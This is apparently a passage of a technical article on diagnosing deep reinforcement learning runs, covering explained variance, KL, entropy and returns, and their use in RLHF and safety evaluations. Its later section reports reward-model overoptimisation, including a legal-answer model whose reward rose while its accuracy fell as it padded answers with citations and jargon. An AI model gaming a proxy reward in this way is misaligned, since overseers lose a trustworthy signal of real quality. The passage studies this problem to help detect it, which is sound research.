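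Predictions of 12, 14, 16 and 18 have an explained variance of 1, the maximum, even if each is too high by 10, because the formula ignores any error that is the same for every prediction. The documentation for scikit-learn's *explained_variance_score*, a common implementation, warns of this and recommends R² in most cases. R² counts the offset and would be −19 here. Logging the mean error alongside the explained variance would also reveal the offset.

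Ray's *explained_variance* never returns less than −1, so the backwards predictions would score −1 instead of −3. If all returns are equal, the formula divides by zero, and scikit-learn by default reports 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for imperfect ones. Every return is 1 in the simplest probe environment, so the researcher has to look at the prediction itself there.

Low explained variance isn't always a sign of a fault. If an episode's return is 0 or 10 purely by chance, no value function can explain any of the variance. High explained variance can also be misleading when the training targets consist partly of the network's own earlier predictions, because the network can fit those targets and still be wrong. Ilyas and colleagues found that value networks fitted their training targets well but missed the true returns by about 50% on Walker2d. Explained variance computed against such targets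 may therefore be near 1 for a poor value function. It is safer to play whole episodes and compare the discounted return with the prediction at the start, as Wang and colleagues do.

A bad value function can stall learning. OpenAI's *Exercises*, part of the same course as Achiam's guide, include an experiment on this that takes about an hour. It trains TRPO on Hopper for a million steps with three seeds, once with 80 steps of value-function fitting after each batch and once with none. According to OpenAI's *Solution to Exercise 2.1*, the agent with a trained value function progresses quickly, while the other gets stuck early on. Three seeds are few, and no fitting at all is an extreme case, but Ilyas and colleagues saw something similar. When they removed the value function's prediction from the update entirely, the reward was almost ten times worse.

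Wang and colleagues tested settings between the extremes by changing only the number of value-fitting steps per batch in a plain policy gradient method. They ran five seeds on each of five robots. The return rose with the number of steps and levelled off at around 50, by which point the prediction error hovered around zero. With that many steps, the plain method matched PPO on three robots and beat it on Ant and Humanoid.

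The comparison with PPO should be read with some caution because Wang and colleagues ran PPO without reward scaling or a falling learning rate, both of which Engstrom and colleagues had found necessary for its best results. These omissions don't affect the comparison between one value-fitting step and 50, or the finding that reward scaling helped the plain method when it took 1 or 10 value-fitting steps but made no significant difference at 100. That finding fits Schulman's remark that many tricks have the same effect, since reward scaling and more value fitting both seem to work by improving the value function.

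The number of value-fitting steps is easy to change by accident. PPO's usual settings split 2,048 steps into minibatches of 64 and go over them ten times, which makes 320 updates to the value function. Using the whole batch at once, with everything else unchanged, reduces this to 10, and in the 2025 paper PPO then failed completely on Hopper. TRPO's default number of value-fitting steps also differs between libraries, from 5 in OpenAI Baselines to 80 in Spinning Up.

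### Returns and episode lengths

Schulman also advised looking at the lowest and highest returns. The sample log on Stable-Baselines3's page shows an average training return of −227 over episodes of 200 steps, which would fit the pendulum task. That average could come from a hundred similar episodes, or from 90 good ones at −150 and ten failures at −920. In the first case the policy needs refinement, while in the second it can't handle some starting positions. A high maximum is encouraging because it shows that the policy sometimes does the right thing, but the maximum also rises with the number of episodes even if the policy isn't learning.

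The average also lags. By default it covers the last 100 episodes, which in this log is 20,000 of the 77,824 steps so far, or about five updates. If the policy had collapsed one update ago, the average would barely have changed.

Episode length is uninformative on the pendulum, where it is always 200 steps, but it is useful on Hopper. The Hopper robot gets 1 point for each step it stays upright, up to 1,000 steps, so a return near 1,000 with full-length episodes often means it has learned to stand still.

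All of these numbers are reliable only if the log is correct. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) deliberately corrupted the data passing between simulator and training program. When they set every reward on the pendulum task to zero, the log showed a return of 0, the best possible, while the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. The minimum and maximum returns would have revealed this fault, because a pendulum that starts hanging down cannot earn exactly 0. Subtler faults don't produce such impossible values. In one mode, a version of Gymnasium, the standard library of RL environments, omitted the first reward of most episodes from its statistics, so a five-step episode worth 15 points appeared as four steps worth 14.

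On the pendulum, a simple threshold on the improvement in return caught only 1 of 21 kinds of fault when up to 10% of values were wrong. Gou and Lu recommend recording every step on both sides and comparing the records. This found every fault they put into the transmitted data and added about 3% to the pendulum's training time. Most of the faults that the learning curves missed did little harm to the final policy. But faults in the rewards or the log also made the reported returns wrong, which can ruin a comparison between two methods.

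### Reading the signals together

A single diagnostic rarely identifies a cause, but combinations narrow the search.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| KL near zero, entropy flat | Learning rate too low; gradient doesn't reach the policy | Probe with one observation and two actions |
| KL jumps, then the return falls | Learning rate too high; too many passes over each batch | Restart from before the jump with smaller or fewer updates |
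| Entropy falls fast, return stays low | Policy settled too early; poor initial policy | Inspect the untrained policy's actions; try an entropy bonus |
| Explained variance near or below zero | Too little value fitting; very noisy returns; rewards credited to the wrong step | More fitting steps; two-step probe |
| Explained variance near 1, return flat or falling | Constant offset; misleading targets; wrong sign in the policy update | Compare predictions with returns from whole episodes |
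| Return rises, behaviour doesn't improve | Error in the reward or the log | Score the saved policy in a fresh copy of the environment |

Jones objects that the effects of a single bug soon spread to every metric. This is true of the wrong sign in the table, which makes the policy worse and so changes the data. Within a few updates, the explained variance may drop too. A researcher who looks only at the end of that run could easily blame the value function.

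Problems take time to spread, however, so a log shows what went wrong first. If the explained variance collapses ten updates before the KL jumps, the value function is the better place to start. The metrics are also useful for comparing a run with an earlier healthy one on the same task, as Schulman did with the hopper, and for ending hopeless runs early, though that calls for more than one signal. *What Broke & Why* recommends that low entropy alone should trigger only a warning, and that a program should stop a run only if the rewards have also lost their variation and the score on held-out tasks isn't improving. Probe environments are better for finding the faulty line of code.

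### Checks that run by themselves

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that automates diagnostics of this kind. RLExplorer monitors a run and prints a warning when, for example, entropy fluctuates or rises early in training, or when the KL between successive updates exceeds 0.1. A KL of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of 0.45 standard deviations and lies well between Schulman's 0.01 and 10. The entropy and KL rules come from Jones's guide, not Schulman's talk, so the tool's results are at most indirect evidence for the talk's advice.

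Bouchoucha and colleagues tried RLExplorer on 11 faulty programs from the forum Stack Overflow, and it diagnosed 10 of their 12 faults. Ten of the programs used Q-learning, and nine ran on CartPole, a very easy balancing task. RLExplorer missed the fault in the only policy gradient program, which computed its discounted returns wrongly, although it did warn that the reward was far too low. The test included no correct programs, so it can't show how often the tool raises a false alarm.

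In a second test, 15 practitioners searched a Q-learning program for five planted faults. They found an average of 0.87 in 15 minutes by hand, then another 3.13 in 10 minutes with RLExplorer, which the paper reports as 3.6 times as many. But they used the tool on the same program, so they already knew the code, and no control group continued by hand for another 10 minutes. The researchers had also marked where the faults were, which removes the hardest part of debugging. The tool probably did help, since six of the 15 found nothing by hand and everyone found at least one fault with it, but 3.6 is likely an overestimate.

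Later work on deep learning in general raises a further doubt about automated diagnosis. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) assembled 5,542 training records with planted faults from 38 programs to compare tests on familiar programs with tests on new ones. It points out that developers of diagnosis tools that learn from such records rarely report tests on new programs, although a researcher with a new program needs those results.

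## How much of the advice holds for RLHF and safety experiments?

Since Schulman's talk, RL has become a standard way to train language models, often with rewards based on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a network called the reward model learns to predict which they prefer. A policy gradient method then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The text so far is the situation, the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action, and a whole response is the episode.

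### Who has used the talk

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) is the clearest example of someone applying the talk to human feedback. Rahtz spent eight months and about $850 in compute reproducing "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents with a learned predictor of human choices. Rahtz recommends the talk for deciding what to measure, and found policy entropy a much more sensitive sign of training progress than episode rewards.

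Even so, Rahtz lost a couple of months to one problem. The program fed images to both the policy and the reward predictor, but Rahtz had normalised them only for the policy. The predictor's accuracy looked fine. Then Rahtz replaced each image with the difference between successive frames, which helped far more than expected. Subtracting frames sets a static background to zero, so the improvement suggested a problem with the scale of the inputs. Schulman's policy gradient diagnostics cover the policy and the value function, and would not have caught a fault in the reward predictor.

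Achiam cites the talk in *Spinning Up* but doesn't link it to any particular recommendation.

The evidence is even weaker for current safety courses. ARENA, a London bootcamp that trains engineers for AI safety work, included a chapter on RL in its early 2026 programme. Its announcement doesn't list the chapter's readings, so we can only guess whether the talk influenced it. *What Broke & Why* pairs symptoms with the first things to check, much as the talk does, and lists *Spinning Up* among its predecessors. This is an indirect connection at most, because anyone who debugs enough silent failures will probably end up with a similar list.

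### Three KL divergences

The KL divergence in the talk compares the policy before and after an update. Training a language model involves two more KL comparisons, so a metric labeled only "KL" could be any of the three.

| What the KL compares | What it measures | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before and after an update | Size of the step | Learning rate too high, or too many passes over the data |
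| Trained model and reference model (a frozen copy of the starting model) | Total drift | Outputs unlike those the reward model learned from |
| Training software and text-generating software, with the same weights | Numerical disagreement | Rounding errors or a bug |

Small policy updates can add up to a large drift. If 100 updates each shift the mean of a Gaussian policy by a KL of 0.01, the KL from the starting policy is 100 when they all go in the same direction, but only about 1 when the directions are random. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty, the KL from the starting policy in their RLHF runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it would if the steps all went in the same direction.

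The software comparison hardly comes up on the pendulum, but it does with language models, because labs often generate text with one program, optimised for speed, and train with another. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical, and the policy update uses the ratio of those probabilities. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), calculating the last layer at higher precision in both programs raised the projected final pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. In the paper's finished recipe, the same change made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one.

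This KL is a convenient test because it should be zero when the trainer and generator have identical weights. But in the setup that Khatri and colleagues settled on, the trainer could be up to eight updates ahead of the generator, so a comparison in the middle of a run would mix numerical errors with real changes to the policy.

### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can add up the KL over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the tokens the model happens to produce. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways to do this. If the tokens come from a distribution q, the other distribution is p, and r = p(x)/q(x), the estimators of KL(q ‖ p) are

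k₁ = −log r

k₂ = ½ (log r)²

k₃ = (r − 1) − log r

Suppose q gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and p gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The true KL is 0.0204. For a single token, k₁ is either 0.223, which is about eleven times the true KL, or −0.182, even though a KL can't be negative. The estimator k₃ is either 0.0231 or 0.0177, and these average to exactly the true KL. The average of k₂ is slightly too high, at 0.0208.

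In Schulman's example, the true KL between two normal distributions is 0.005. The standard deviation of k₁ is 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k₃. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value therefore takes 40,000 samples with k₁ and about 200 with k₃. At a true KL of 0.5, k₂ is 25% too high on average, while k₃ remains unbiased.

The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which cites Schulman's post, warns that k₃ is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution that the program treats as their source. A program breaks this condition if it generates text with one piece of software and takes q from another. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes another estimator to reduce the noise of k₁. The estimator uses a standard statistical technique to replace part of the random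 sampling with an exact average.

It also matters whether KL is measured per token or per response. A KL of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over a response of 500 tokens. Schulman's reference points of 0.01 and 10 were for policies that choose one action at a time, so they shouldn't be applied to whole responses.

### Entropy in language models

The talk advises shrinking the policy's last layer to almost nothing so that its initial entropy is high. Doing this to a pretrained language model would make every token about equally likely and wipe out what the model had learned. RL on a language model starts from a policy that is already far from random, and usually makes it even less random.

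Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. When they did nothing to preserve entropy, it fell almost to zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Validation performance R followed entropy H closely:

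R = −a eᴴ + b

where a and b depend on the model and the data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy would be 34% at H = 0.6 and 48% at H = 0.1, and it could never exceed 50%. If this relationship holds, a run whose entropy is already at 0.1 has little left to gain.

Entropy falls because RL mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely, which makes the policy more certain. Rewarding a rare token makes it less certain. Cui and colleagues therefore restricted updates on tokens with both high probability and high advantage. The *Recipe* page for their method in verl, an RL library, reports average improvements over ordinary training of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained about 15% on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, but those sets are small.

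Other results suggest that entropy is less useful as a predictor. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses. Entropy fell along nearly identical curves, yet the model trained with larger batches did much better on other benchmarks at every stage. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites work in which minimising entropy improved performance. Entropy is probably more useful for tracking how far a run has progressed than for judging which of two setups is better.

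Calibration may be another reason to avoid entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with a more severe collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

Schulman wanted a measure of how many different situations a policy reaches, and recent work on language models comes closer to one. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 16 answers to each of 240 questions by strategy. RL on mathematics reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't tried in its own 16 attempts, so training did more than reduce the number of strategies.

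### Training without a value function

Many language-model runs have no value function, so there is no explained variance to monitor. A common method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the average of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The group's average reward replaces the value function's prediction as the baseline. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

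If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so the share of such groups is worth tracking. When the model solves a question 1% of the time, 85% of groups contain no correct answer, which is the problem Schulman's random-policy test was meant to reveal. Khatri and colleagues found that excluding groups with identical rewards raised projected final performance, as did permanently dropping questions the model already solved at least 90% of the time. When the reward stays at zero, *What Broke & Why* recommends checking the variation within groups, the code that extracts the answer, and the reward for correct formatting.

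Schulman's advice to monitor episode length carries over well. A language model usually has a length limit, and a response cut off by it may never reach an answer. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments with batches of 768, training typically became unstable when the limit cut off 10 to 15% of responses. In runs of their final recipe on the same model, the share of responses cut off stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

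Explained variance still applies where there is a value function, as in RLHF with PPO or in VAPO, a 2025 method for long reasoning that brought the value function back.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Achiam recommends debugging on tasks that take less than five minutes. Short runs can also find bugs in language-model training, but they are a poor guide to which method will be best after 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this problem. They described the pass rate R after an amount of computing C with the curve

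R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing that brings half the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, leaving out the earliest part, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

Their results also show how a short comparison can mislead. With batches of 768, the fitted curve reaches half of its total gain after 2,542 GPU-hours. With batches of 2,048, it has reached only about 8% of its total gain by then, so a researcher who stopped there would choose the smaller batch. But the larger batch has a higher ceiling, 0.645 compared with 0.610. The difference exceeds the 0.02 margin that Khatri and colleagues derived from three repeated runs, and it fits Schulman's preference for large batches.

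Predicting the 100,000-hour run took half of its computing budget, and these forecasts concern problems similar to those in the training data. Cheng and colleagues tested the same kind of curve on a wider range of tasks, extending two runs to nearly twice the computing used for the fit. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. A curve with a ceiling and one that rises without limit often fitted the early data almost equally well, and each was better for one of the two runs. An early fit may therefore give little information about where the ceiling is.

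Performance outside the training domain can even fall. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. This is a good reason to follow Schulman's advice to keep rerunning old benchmarks.

### A healthy run with the wrong goal

None of these checks can show whether the reward is right, which is their main limitation for safety. The reward model in RLHF only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimised hard enough against it may learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

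Schulman worked with Gao and others to measure this effect. They needed a true score to compare with the reward model's, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. In effect, this was a toy problem for RLHF, because the gold model defined the right answer.

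The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL from the initial model, the gold score under RL followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the formula was R(d) = d (α − βd). The constants depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data, among other things. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the illustrative values α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the model is best at a KL of about 20 and is no better than before training at a KL of about 148.

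Every policy diagnostic could look normal in such a run. The updates could be small, entropy could fall gradually, and the value function could predict the proxy's rewards well. The KL from the reference model is more relevant, but finding the peak still requires some measure of true quality. In these experiments, penalising this KL worked like stopping early and didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the settings.

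The gold model always labels the better-scoring response as preferred, whereas people make mistakes and may choose responses that only appear to be what they want. The real problem could therefore be worse than the curves show.

Later work has extended the result in several directions:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.
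- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far optimisation can safely go with M human comparisons. In their theory, the KL budget should grow like log M and the achievable gain like its square root. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons about doubles log M, so 500 times as much data would support roughly twice the KL and 40% more gain, ignoring constants. Their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted the predicted gains well, but they selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train a policy.
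- *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller benefits each time.

A decline depends on whether a proxy's errors favour the kind of response that optimisation produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks all responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no harm.

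*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that became less accurate on legal questions as GRPO training raised its reward. Between steps 15 and 45, its training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007, below the level that Schulman called very small. In a test on 320 questions after the full run, there were 141 that only the original model answered correctly and 4 that only the trained model did. The trained model's answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

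Only an independent measure of quality could reveal this. A researcher can score saved versions of the model on questions held out of training, using correct answers or human judgements rather than the reward model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends checking whether the proxy still ranks known cases in the same order as an independent assessment. This check would also have been useful to Rahtz, whose reward predictor seemed accurate while its rewards were badly scaled.

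### Experiments without reinforcement learning

A large part of safety research doesn't use RL at all. ARENA, for example, also teaches participants to study the inner workings of language models and to build evaluations, which test a model for a particular ability or behaviour. Another common tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts, say, whether a statement is deceptive. (It has nothing to do with Jones's probe environments.)

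The policy diagnostics don't apply to experiments on a finished model, which has no successive policies to compare and no value function to check. The more general parts of the talk do seem to apply, though only by analogy, since Schulman was talking about RL.

Tests with known answers are easy to construct. An evaluation that measures how often a model complies with harmful requests should give 0% for a dummy program that always refuses and 100% for one that always complies. If it doesn't, the grading is faulty. A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new examples. A clearly better result suggests test data has leaked into training.

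Baselines are just as important. If 90% of the statements in a test are honest, a probe with 90% accuracy may have learned nothing, because always answering "honest" would score the same. Schulman also advises controlling the system by hand. The equivalent for an evaluation is to have a person attempt it with exactly the instructions and tools the model gets. That person will soon notice if a file is missing or a question has no correct answer.

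*What Broke & Why* mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 independent samples and 2.2 with 500. Small samples are especially a problem when the behaviour is rare. If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in 36 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 8% at the 95% confidence level. If it shows none in 500 trials, the upper limit is 0.6%.

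Researchers also make many choices in an evaluation, including the prompt, the grader and the threshold for failure. If they make these choices after seeing the results, they can easily pick a combination that looks good by chance, as in Schulman's chart that presents one algorithm as three. Achiam advises running new final experiments and committing in advance to report the results, whatever they are. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends fixing the statistic, the sampling plan and the calculation of uncertainty before looking at a new release.
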